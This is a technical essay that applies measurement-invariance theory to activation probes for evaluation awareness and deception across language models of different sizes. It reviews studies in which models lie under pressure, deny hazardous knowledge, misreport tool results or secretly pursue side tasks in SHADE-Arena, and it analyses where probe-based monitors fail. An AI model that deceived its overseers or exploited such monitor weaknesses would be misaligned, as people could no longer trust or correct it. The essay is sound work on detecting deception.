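The construct may be absent from the small model. If so, a probe refitted to that model still gives a reading for every case, but the reading reflects something else. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared three sizes of Llama 2 on true and false statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 7-billion-parameter model, activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the token "eighty". They plotted only the two directions with the most variance, so truth may have been present in a direction with less variance. Training can matter as much as size. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* reports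 that directions for psychological traits matched the relationships between questionnaires in large instruction-tuned models, but not in base models, which lack that tuning.

One construct in the small model may also correspond to two in the large one. For example, the large model might represent the falsity of a statement separately from an instruction to mislead. Suppose the first two readings reflect one of these constructs, the last two reflect the other, the loadings are as before, and the two constructs correlate at 0.2. The first product is still 0.168, but the other two fall to about 0.007, so the one-factor model clearly fails.

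A change of sign is harder to notice. If the fourth loading is −0.5 in the large model, all three products are −0.168, so a single factor fits both models perfectly, and only a comparison of the loadings shows the problem. By the strict definition this is not a configural failure, because the loading is not zero in either model. But averaging the four readings would no longer make sense. Marks and Tegmark found something similar inside the Llama 2 family. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true "larger than" statements lay on one side of the false ones and true "smaller than" statements on the opposite side. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true statements of both kinds lay on the same side. Language models' tendency to agree with both ordinary and reversed questionnaire items produces the same fault. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues found correlations between the two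 kinds of item of −0.69 to −0.82 in humans, but +0.61 to +0.81 in 56 language models.

Finally, a refitted probe may pick up a different cue in each model. Because all four readings within a model share that cue, a single factor can still explain them well in both models. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found such a cue in probes for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes learned to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. When Devbunova had the user requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems, a probe flagged 94.5% of them as tests. It flagged none of the conversational texts from an evaluation dataset. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone made almost no difference, so the cue was format, not style.

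Training on both formats in both classes cut the false alarms to 7.2%. However, the new probe was tested on the same four collections of text it was trained on, so the drop may only reflect the probe recognising those collections. Neither version of the probe flagged any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks, even though all of them are tests.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

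Chaudhary and colleagues' power law for evaluation awareness is the best-known claim about how a probed property changes with model size. Manek (2026) used almost the same method in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* and found no such law.

Both studies started from 203 contrasting prompts about testing and real use. At every layer, the probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two classes. The studies then ran 400 texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset through each model, projected the activations onto this direction, averaged over the tokens and computed an AUROC. Each model's score was the AUROC at its best layer.

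Chaudhary and colleagues report 15 models from four families, although their list names only ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. They also ran Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters but excluded them from the main analysis, citing an unusual pattern across layers and earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. In their appendix, the Qwen models show no rise with size.

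A claim to a general law is weaker if it leaves out a model family partly because that family's results look different. Manek included six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2, and also asked each model directly whether a text came from a test or from real use. In the table, depth is the best layer's position as a share of all layers, and an accuracy of 0.5 is what guessing would give.

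| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
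| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

AUROC falls steadily with size in Gemma 2. In Qwen 2.5 it rises, drops at 7 billion parameters, then partly recovers. With 200 texts in each class, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024 by the usual approximation. The gap between the two largest Qwen models could therefore be noise, but the fall in Gemma 2 is much too large to be explained that way.

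Manek also checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the test texts. Given the first 60% of a question, they reproduced the rest no better than the other model families did. All 11 models were also worse at predicting these texts than comparable ones from the same dataset, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Indirect exposure, for example through discussions of AI testing in the training data, remains possible.

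The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both, and the results for it agree. Neither study found a steady rise, and both found that the second layer was best in the 32-billion-parameter model. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are different generations, so the fall in one does not refute a rise in the other. Manek's results do refute a law that holds for every family. A power law could not continue indefinitely in any case, because AUROC cannot differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

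Neither study tests configural invariance, since each takes only one score per text, from the chosen layer. Scores from neighbouring layers would be poor substitutes for separate indicators, because each layer adds to the previous layer's output, so errors carry over.

### Reversed probes and the best of many layers

Chaudhary and colleagues plot the distance of AUROC from 0.5, which treats a reversed probe as a strong one. Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 in a small model and 0.15 in a large one. The distances are 0.30 and 0.35, so the large model appears more aware of being tested, even though its probe has changed sign and usually ranks real use above tests. The distance is a reasonable measure of whether a model has some information about the label, but not of how much of the construct it has.

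Manek's figures have a related problem. Manek subtracted the average for real use from the average for tests, so a probe that works as intended should give tests higher readings. But Manek counted real use as the positive class when computing AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.79, taken literally, means that real-use texts tend to get higher readings than tests. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, because the direction came from the activation on a single answer token while the readings were averaged over whole texts, and treats AUROC as a measure of separation in either direction. However, the table gives only the highest AUROC across layers. If Gemma 2 27B had a layer with an AUROC of 0.15, it would not appear in the table, but Chaudhary and colleagues would have counted it as a distance of 0.35 from 0.5. The two studies could therefore disagree about the same model. This is an inference from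 the published methods, and the peak values alone do not show whether it happened.

Taking the best layer also favours deeper models, because they have more chances to score well by luck. Both studies chose the layer on the same 400 texts used for the final score. If no layer carried any information and the layers were independent, the largest distance from 0.5 would typically be about 0.06 with 18 layers and 0.08 with 80. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the advantage from sampling noise is probably smaller than this, and too small to create a strong trend. A larger bias could come from real but irrelevant differences between the two sets of texts, such as vocabulary, because a model with more layers has more chances to contain a direction that picks them up. Choosing the layer on separate texts would remove the bias from sampling noise but not the bias from these irrelevant differences.

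The prompt format also matters. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's), and the default gave a much higher peak than the other two. Some of the variation between model families may therefore come from how well the template suits each model.

### When a change of layer matters

In Manek's study, the best layer moves from near the end of the small Qwen models to near the start of the large ones, and Gemma 2 shows a weaker version of this shift. Configural invariance concerns how constructs relate to indicators, not where in the network a researcher takes the reading, so a change of layer does not by itself break it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, similarly distinguishes components that do the same job in two models from components that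 sit in the same place. In Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, Trott found that components attending to the previous token emerged at similar points in training, but their positions varied more.

The best layer also depends on how researchers extract a word's activation. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as frequency and emotional tone. Whether the word appeared alone or in a sentence shifted the best layers about as much as changing the model did. The order in which properties peaked was more stable than the exact layers. For example, word frequency peaked earlier than emotional tone. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared twelve models and found that the best layer for emotions depended more on model family than on size.

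The largest shift in Manek's table is harder to explain as only a change of layer. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek took activations before each layer's attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. Before the first attention step, an activation depends only on its own token. Since the answer token was the letter A or B, the probe's direction can only be the difference between the vectors for those two letters. The AUROC of 0.754 would then reflect which tokens appear in the texts, not whether the model recognises a test. This inference relies on Manek's statement that the layer count starts at one. If it started at zero, the activations would already have passed through one layer.

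The best probe in the 3-billion-parameter model, by contrast, reads activations near the end of the network. Manek tentatively suggests that large models may represent the context of a whole prompt more abstractly and so make it available earlier. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a signal that peaks before the model has combined the tokens. It seems more likely that the probes detect different cues in the two models, so their AUROCs should not be compared as measurements of the same construct.

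### Is deception one construct?

Deception covers behaviour as different as inventing a fact, leaving one out and denying knowledge of a secret. If these are separate constructs inside a model, a single deception score has no fixed meaning within that model, and comparing it with another model's score would be even harder.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* provides the most detailed evidence that different kinds of deception need different probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception. A general probe had an AUROC of 0.984 when the model tried to convince someone of a falsehood about itself, but only 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697 on that same set. Across ten datasets, the general probe averaged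 0.689 and the best specialised probe for each dataset averaged 0.797.

The second average is somewhat inflated because they picked each specialised probe after seeing its results on the dataset. When they picked the probe using half of a dataset, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so a large part of the advantage is real. The probes' readings also fell into groups. Six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion and exaggeration, had an average correlation of about 0.85 with one another. Another six, including those for concealment and overt lies, formed a looser group with an average correlation of 0.53. Three more formed a third group, and the probe for counterfeiting belonged to none. This suggests that the probes measure a few constructs rather than one or 16. But their labels are only a rough guide to what they detect. On artificial examples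 of each kind, the matching probe ranked among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases.

Other probes reverse between kinds of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them when models falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. In Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), a logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.14, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. New probes trained on the hazardous-knowledge dataset reached 0.94 or more, so the activations contained information about which answers were lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai conclude that the model represents the two kinds of lies in opposite ways. But the probe might be responding to something that accompanies the lies, such as refusal, which they mention as a complication.

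The sign can even depend on depth. When the model chose wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, the same type of probe had an AUROC of 0.64 a fifth of the way through the network and 0.31 two thirds of the way through. A researcher who probed two models at different depths could therefore mistake an effect of depth for an effect of model size.

Models may represent truth along more than one dimension. Bürger and colleagues found that models represent it in a multidimensional subspace, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) builds on that finding. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) also found several truth-related directions in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with weaker separation between them in the smaller models.

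Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, come closest to comparing the structure of deception across model sizes. They asked Qwen 2.5 models to argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions, and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. They then repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one. The most accurate layer stayed at about two thirds of the depth, whereas Manek's best layer for evaluation awareness moved from one end of the network to the other in the same model family.

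Many directions can carry the same information, just as several questions can measure one trait, so the difference in the number of rounds does not show that one construct in the small model has become five in the large one. The larger model's activation vectors have 2.5 times as many dimensions, which leaves more room for such copies, and a probe that starts with higher accuracy has further to fall. The models also followed the instructions to different degrees. An automatic judge classed 66.5% of responses as deceptive in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 79.2% in the largest. Part of the difference in structure could therefore come from the responses rather than from the models' representations.

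Natarajan and colleagues extended one analysis to Llama 3.3 70B. The choice of instructions explained 71.0% of the variation in probe performance there, and 70.6% in Gemma 2 9B. Instructions therefore matter about equally in both models, but the probes may not fall into the same groups. Repeating the correlation analysis on the same transcripts in a small and a large model of one family would come much closer to a configural test, but no published study appears to have done this. Configural testing is practical with language models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports configural tests on the written answers of four models set up to imitate people. When the models received only demographic information, two of them matched the human pattern in full, and the other two matched it only after some items were removed.

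## Metric invariance: whether one step in the construct moves the reading equally

Two probes can reflect the same construct but respond to it with different strength. When the construct rises by one unit, the reading might rise by 1 in the small model and by 2 in the large one. Metric invariance, the second level, rules this out by requiring equal loadings.

### What equal loadings allow

In the factor model, the expected reading is τ + λη. If the construct rises by Δη, the expected reading rises by λΔη, whatever the intercept, so researchers can compare changes and slopes between models when the loadings are equal. For example, if a researcher adds reasons to lie to a system prompt one at a time, each reason might raise the reading by 0.5 in the small model and by 1 in the large one. With equal loadings, this means that each reason moves the construct twice as far in the large model, but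 if the large model's loading is twice the small model's, each reason moves the construct by the same amount in both.

Equal loadings also make variances and covariances of the construct comparable. A correlation between two constructs has no units, so in principle it does not depend on the loadings. Researchers usually check the loadings first anyway, because very different loadings make it doubtful that the constructs are the same. Equal loadings are not enough to compare correlations between raw readings, because noise weakens those correlations. Averages still cannot be compared, because the intercepts may differ.

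### Setting the units with an anchor

If we double every construct value in a model and halve every loading, the expected readings stay the same. Researchers usually fix the units by setting the anchor's loading to 1 in both groups, so the other loadings are relative to the anchor's.

Four follow-up questions might have loadings of 1, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5 in the small model, with the first question as the anchor. If the large model's loadings are 1, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9, the fourth question clearly behaves differently. But if only the anchor has changed, and the large model's true loadings are 2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5, setting the anchor to 1 rescales them to 1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.25. The three unchanged questions then appear to have changed, and the change in the anchor is hidden.

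If all four loadings double, dividing by the anchor still gives 1, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5. The test compares only these ratios, so it finds no difference. In the factor model, the wider spread of readings then counts as a wider spread in the construct. Whether one step in the construct moves the reading equally also depends on the anchor, which the researcher has to justify on other grounds.

A set of cases can serve as the anchor instead. A researcher could run the same transcripts through both models, some with a clearly contradicted fact and some without, and define one unit for each model as the difference between the probe's readings on the two kinds. This assumes that the small model represents the contradiction as fully as the large one.

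### Comparing free and equal loadings

The test compares two versions of the factor model. One leaves the loadings free to differ between the language models, and the other forces them to be equal. Statisticians call the versions nested because the second is the first with added constraints.

Four indicators have four variances and six covariances, so there are 20 numbers to explain across two language models. If the loadings can differ between the language models, the factor model has 16 parameters, with three loadings (the anchor's is fixed), four noise variances and one construct variance for each language model. That leaves 20 − 16 = 4 degrees of freedom. Requiring equal loadings removes three parameters, which raises the degrees of freedom to 7.

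The chi-square statistic measures how far the observed variances and covariances lie from those the factor model implies. Forcing the loadings to be equal cannot lower it. If the loadings are equal, the increase follows a chi-square distribution with 7 − 4 = 3 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time. If the statistic rose from 5.1 to 21.3, for example, the researcher would reject metric invariance, because equal loadings would produce a rise that large only about once in a thousand tests.

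With many cases, the chi-square test rejects equal loadings even when the differences are trivial. Suppose a small mismatch adds 3 points to chi-square per 1,000 cases. With 1,000 cases, the expected increase is 6 (3 from chance and 3 from the mismatch), which is not significant. With 20,000 cases, it is 63 (3 from chance and 60 from the mismatch), and the test decisively rejects equal loadings, although the mismatch is the same size.

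Researchers therefore also look at the comparative fit index:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ² and df are the chi-square and degrees of freedom of the factor model, and χ²₀ and df₀ are those of a baseline model in which the indicators are uncorrelated. The numerator and denominator both grow with the number of cases. If the baseline's misfit is 1,000 points per 1,000 cases and the version with free loadings fits exactly, equal loadings lower CFI by 0.003 whether there are 1,000 cases or 20,000. The usual rule rejects equal loadings when CFI falls by more than 0.01, so it would accept them here.

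The rule has its own weakness in large samples, where it may miss a difference in loadings that a researcher could estimate precisely, as with 20,000 transcripts. It is especially lenient when the indicators correlate strongly, as several readings from one probe are likely to, because the baseline model then fits very badly and the denominator is large. Researchers can give more information by reporting the loadings with their margins of error and asking whether the difference would matter for the comparison at hand.

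Both methods also need care when transcripts share a source. Hollinsworth and colleagues built four kinds of transcript from the same original conversations for much of their dataset of falsehoods. The standard chi-square test treats these related transcripts as independent, so it overstates the amount of evidence.

### Several indicators and graded cases

Most probe studies take one reading per transcript and divide the transcripts into two classes. They can then estimate the gap between the classes' average readings, λΔη, and the spread within each class, but not λ and Δη separately.

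Several indicators let us estimate the ratios between loadings. A configural test needs four indicators, but three are enough for a metric test because requiring the same loadings in both models leaves 2 degrees of freedom.

Graded cases show whether the reading rises in even steps. For example, the average readings for transcripts with zero, one, two and three contradicted facts might be 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the small model and 0, 2.8, 2.9 and 3 in the large one. Comparing only transcripts with zero and three contradictions would show a gap of 3 in both models, but not that the first contradiction moves the large model's reading almost three times as far as the small model's.

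The way researchers compute a reading can create such a bend. Hollinsworth and colleagues pass each layer's linear-probe score through the logistic function before averaging over layers. Raising the score from 0 to 1 increases the resulting probability by 0.23, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases it by only 0.01. If a large model's cases lie further from zero, its loading will look smaller for this reason alone. A metric test should therefore use the scores from before the logistic step.

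Some existing data would allow a rough test. Hollinsworth and colleagues took readings after three different follow-up questions at every step of an agent's work, in nine models. They published a separate AUROC for each question, but not the covariances between the readings. In another experiment, on politically sensitive questions, an automatic judge scored answers from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to contain a falsehood. The researchers kept only answers scoring above 90 or below 10, which is sensible for a clean AUROC but discards the cases in between. The scores reflect the judge's confidence, so they would only roughly indicate how false an answer was.

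### Why AUROC cannot settle the matter

Larger models often have higher AUROCs, and it is tempting to conclude that their probes have larger loadings. To see why this does not follow, take a positive case with construct value η₁ and a negative case with η₀, and let Δη be the difference between them. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and independent between cases, the difference between the two readings has a mean of λΔη and a standard deviation of √2σ, because the two noise variances add up. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

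AUROC = Φ(λΔη / (√2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The loading appears only in combination with the construct gap and the noise. The table shows what happens when each of them changes.

| Case | λ | Δη | σ | Labelled lies that are lies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.921 |
| Larger loading | 1.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.988 |
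| Less noise | 1 | 1 | 0.3125 | 100% | 0.988 |
| Larger construct gap | 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.988 |
| Larger loading, more noise | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.921 |
| False labels | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.837 |

Only a change in the loading violates metric invariance. Less noise violates only strict invariance, a stricter level that also requires equal noise. A larger construct gap is a true difference between the cases. In the fifth row, the loading has doubled but AUROC is unchanged.

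In the last row, 20% of the small model's labelled lies are not lies, perhaps because the model had not learned the relevant facts. If the readings for these cases have the same distribution as those for honest answers, each case has an even chance of outranking an honest answer, and AUROC is 0.8 × 0.921 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.837. In general, if a fraction m of the labelled lies are not lies, the distance between AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by that fraction. The same holds for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the fraction of lies flagged and the fraction of honest answers not flagged.

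Refitting a probe in each model makes raw loadings even less informative. If two equally large classes have normally distributed readings with the same standard deviation s and means that differ by D, the log-odds that a case is positive rise by D/s² per unit of the reading. A well-calibrated logistic probe gives its readings in log-odds, so D/s² must equal 1, which makes D equal to s².

An AUROC of 0.921 corresponds to D/s = 2, so D = 4, and an AUROC of 0.988 corresponds to D/s = 3.2, so D = 10.24. With a construct gap of 1 in both models, the loadings are 4 and 10.24, even if the only difference is that the large model's activations are less noisy. Calibrated probes with different AUROCs on the same construct gap therefore cannot have equal loadings in log-odds. Comparing the remaining loadings is informative only after an anchor has set common units.

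### Four lie detectors in 31 models

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the broadest study of lie detection across model sizes. It tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers kept the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answer. Each model then answered each question twice, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that induced a lie through pressure, role play or direct instruction. The test set had about 5,000 samples and 64 prompts of each kind.

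Two of the detectors are probes. The "Apollo probe", named after the research group that developed it, is trained on true and false facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and its reading is averaged over the tokens of the answer. The "Did-You-Lie" probe takes its reading where the model replies yes or no when asked whether it lied. A third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and classifies the model by how strongly it favours each answer. The fourth is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which judges the transcript, including the written reasoning, without the system prompt.

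For all four, balanced accuracy rose with the tested model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability benchmarks. The rank correlations were 0.41 to 0.71. Squaring them suggests that capability accounts for 17% to 50% of the variation in the models' ranks. Cooney and colleagues see this as some evidence that more capable models represent their own honesty in a more accessible form.

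Capability is not the same as size, as these selected results show:

| Model | Capability index | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
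| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Both probes did better in Qwen3.5 4B than in Qwen3 32B, which is eight times as large but from the previous generation. Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, has the highest capability score in the study but middling results on both probes. Part of the judge's correlation probably comes from whether a model writes out reasoning before answering, because the judge's four lowest scores belong to older models that do not.

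The Gemma 4 results come closest to evidence about loadings. From the smallest to the largest model, the Apollo probe improved from 0.79 to 0.95, while the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.76 to 0.68. False labels cannot explain the opposite changes, because both probes were scored against the same labels, and errors in them would have lowered both results. If the two readings reflect one construct, the loading, the noise or the position of the threshold must have changed differently for the two probes, but the published figures do not show which.

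The probes could also differ in form between models. Cooney and colleagues trained every probe separately in each model and used a further 3,000 samples to choose its layer and its type of classifier, which could be a difference of averages, a logistic regression or a small neural network. The questions varied too, because each model's set included only questions it could answer, and a less knowledgeable model's questions were presumably easier. Balanced accuracy further complicates the comparison because it depends on the threshold as well as on how well the readings separate the classes.

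### Nine models and the FIBS dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same training transcripts for every model, a dataset of 28 transcript families called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). Nineteen families, with 76% of the transcripts, start from existing datasets and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first answer and the reply to this question can each be honest or deceptive, giving four combinations. Another 18% of the transcripts come mostly from deception games, instructions or pressure to lie, and conversations in which the assistant had already behaved disreputably. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports what a tool returned.

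The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong about whether the text contains a contradiction. This estimate doesn't measure whether a particular small model noticed the contradiction. Nearly all the transcripts also come from sources other than the model being probed.

The researchers trained four kinds of probe, from linear ones to a small transformer, and tested them in SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent has an ordinary task and, in half the episodes, a hidden side task. They planned 700 episodes per model. An automatic judge marked the first step that served the side task, and that step and all later ones counted as positive. After each step, the researchers asked the agent, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the difference between the probe's readings on "No." and "Yes."

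In the two families with several sizes, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, every probe had a far lower AUROC on the smallest model. The ninth model, Kimi K3, is the only one from its family. The next table gives the share of side-task episodes in which the judge saw the agent begin the side task, and the share of positive steps that the probes flagged at a 1% false-positive rate. The covariance probe uses both the average activations and how activations vary together across tokens.

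| Model | Side task begun | Flagged by the covariance probe | Flagged by the best of the four probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 32% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 94% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 97% | 70.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 99.7% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano (30B) | 90% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super (120B) | 85% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
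| Nemotron-3 Ultra (550B) | 86% | 29.1% | 45.6% |

In Qwen3.5, detection improves sharply up to 27 billion parameters and then levels off, although the largest model is almost 15 times that size. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the probes improve with model capability and will probably remain effective for future models. The results support this in that detection did not collapse in the largest models, but they don't show steady improvement.

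The 2-billion-parameter model is a poor basis for comparison. It completed none of the main tasks, exceeded its context limit in 287 of the 700 episodes and began the side task in only 66. Some of its apparent side-task steps may have been confused actions, and a denial after such a step need not contradict anything the model represents. This explanation fits Nemotron-3 Nano less well, because it began the side task slightly more often than the larger models in its family, and detection was still much weaker than in those models.

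The training procedure may have favoured the large models. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the optimisation settings on the largest Qwen3.5 model, checked them on Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3, then used them for all nine models. Even on Kimi K3, the small neural networks reached a validation AUROC of 0.917 with these settings, compared with 0.946 under the best settings. The researchers did not report a similar check on the smallest models, where badly fitted weights could add noise to the readings.

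### Better readings or truer labels

Larger loadings, less noise or more accurate labels in larger models would each produce the same trend in both studies. The labels are the easiest to examine. In the study by Boxo and colleagues, where probes also became more accurate as models grew, the share of intended deceptions that the judge accepted rose from 66.5% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 79.2% in the 14-billion-parameter model. If a probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on correctly labelled cases in both models, and scored failed deceptions like honest responses, its measured balanced accuracy would be 0.80 in the small model and 0.86 in the large one. The labels alone would therefore create a difference of six percentage points.

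Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. A model playing a role may sincerely adopt the false belief, and its answer would then not be a lie by their definition. They therefore recommend their test set mainly for comparing detectors.

Their judge's balanced accuracy puts a rough limit on the share of false labels. If a share m of the labelled lies are not lies, and the judge correctly declines to flag them, its balanced accuracy cannot exceed 1 − m/2. It was 0.85 in Qwen3 4B, so at most 30% of the labelled lies were not lies. Correcting the Apollo probe's score of 0.64 for that many false labels raises it to 0.50 + 0.14/0.70 = 0.70, still well below the 0.87 it reached in Qwen3 14B. False labels in the smaller model would therefore explain at most 0.06 of the 0.23 difference. The 30% limit would be too low if the judge also mistook sincere role play for lying.

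One of the FIBS experiments also suggests that labels are not the whole explanation. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model a multiple-choice question ten times and used the question only if all ten answers agreed, which is fairly good evidence of what the model believed. They then gave the model a hint that pointed to another answer. Detection was still weakest in the two models that use the fewest parameters per token, Qwen3.5 2B and Nemotron-3 Nano. However, a hint might more easily change what a small model believes.

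The size effect is much smaller when all models process the same prewritten answers. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained linear probes on the middle layer of five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Each example had a system prompt containing facts, a user's question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer, so the labels did not depend on what a model wrote. AUROC tended to rise with size but exceeded 0.98 in every model. The researchers infer that larger models' internal representations are better suited to detecting deception.

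These results show that even a model with 0.6 billion parameters can support an excellent probe when the text is clean and the test resembles the training data. Much of the weakness of small models in the other studies may therefore come from the answers they write or from the shift between training and test data. The same researchers suggest that answers written by the tested models are harder for a linear probe partly because those models follow instructions less well.

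Loadings can differ between models even when all the AUROCs are high. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to λΔη/σ = 2.9, and an AUROC of 0.999 to 4.4. With the same construct gap and the same noise, the second loading would be about 1.5 times the first.

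## Scalar invariance: whether a threshold means the same in both models

A threshold turns a probe's reading into a decision, such as whether to send a transcript to a human reviewer. A threshold means the same in two models only if cases with equal amounts of the construct have equal expected readings in both. This requires scalar invariance, the third level of invariance, in which both loadings and intercepts are equal across the models.

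### Why averages need equal intercepts

Suppose a probe has the same loading λ in both models. If the construct averages μ_S in the small model and μ_L in the large one, the average readings differ by

(τ_L − τ_S) + λ(μ_L − μ_S)

A researcher observes only the total gap. If the intercepts are equal, the first term is zero, and dividing the gap by λ gives the true difference.

To test scalar invariance, researchers add the average readings to the factor model and force the intercepts to be equal. Four indicators in two language models give eight averages. The factor model explains these with five parameters, four shared intercepts and one difference in the average construct, which leaves 3 degrees of freedom. Researchers judge the rise in chi-square or the fall in CFI as they do for loadings. If the test fails, they may free some intercepts and keep the rest equal.

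The test still cannot detect a bias that raises all the readings in proportion to their loadings. When the loadings are about equal, a change in the probe's constant b has this effect.

That constant depends on the training data. If a researcher trains a logistic probe on one lie for every nine honest answers instead of equal numbers, the readings fall by about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), while the direction stays roughly the same. The ratio of lies to honest answers can easily differ between models. For their Did-You-Lie probe, Cooney and colleagues discarded training conversations in which an honest model falsely confessed to lying. This could remove more honest examples from a weak model's training data than from a strong one's.

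Balanced training data do not make the intercepts equal either. In the earlier example of two calibrated probes with AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.988, the average readings for lies and honest answers were 4 units apart in the first model and 10.24 in the second. With balanced classes, zero lies halfway between the two averages, so honest answers average −2 in the first model and −5.12 in the second.

### One threshold for two models

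Suppose a small model has a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0, and a large model has a loading of 1.6 and an intercept of 0.4. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. A case with a construct value of 0.5 has an expected reading of 0.5 in the small model and 0.4 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.2 in the large one. The expected readings differ by 0.7 for the same construct value, with 0.4 of the difference coming from the intercepts and 0.3 from the loadings.

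In harmless cases, the construct is at zero. A threshold of 1.2 is then 2.4 standard deviations above the expected reading in the small model, so the probe flags 0.8% of these cases. In the large model, the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations above the expected reading, so the probe flags 5.5%. The loadings don't affect these rates because they are multiplied by zero, so the difference in intercepts alone makes false alarms almost seven times as common in the large model.

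### Equal false alarms, unequal severity

The usual remedy is to give each model its own threshold. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of the model's answers to prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A normal variable lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so the threshold in the example is τ + 2.326σ, which is 1.163 in the small model and 1.563 in the large one.

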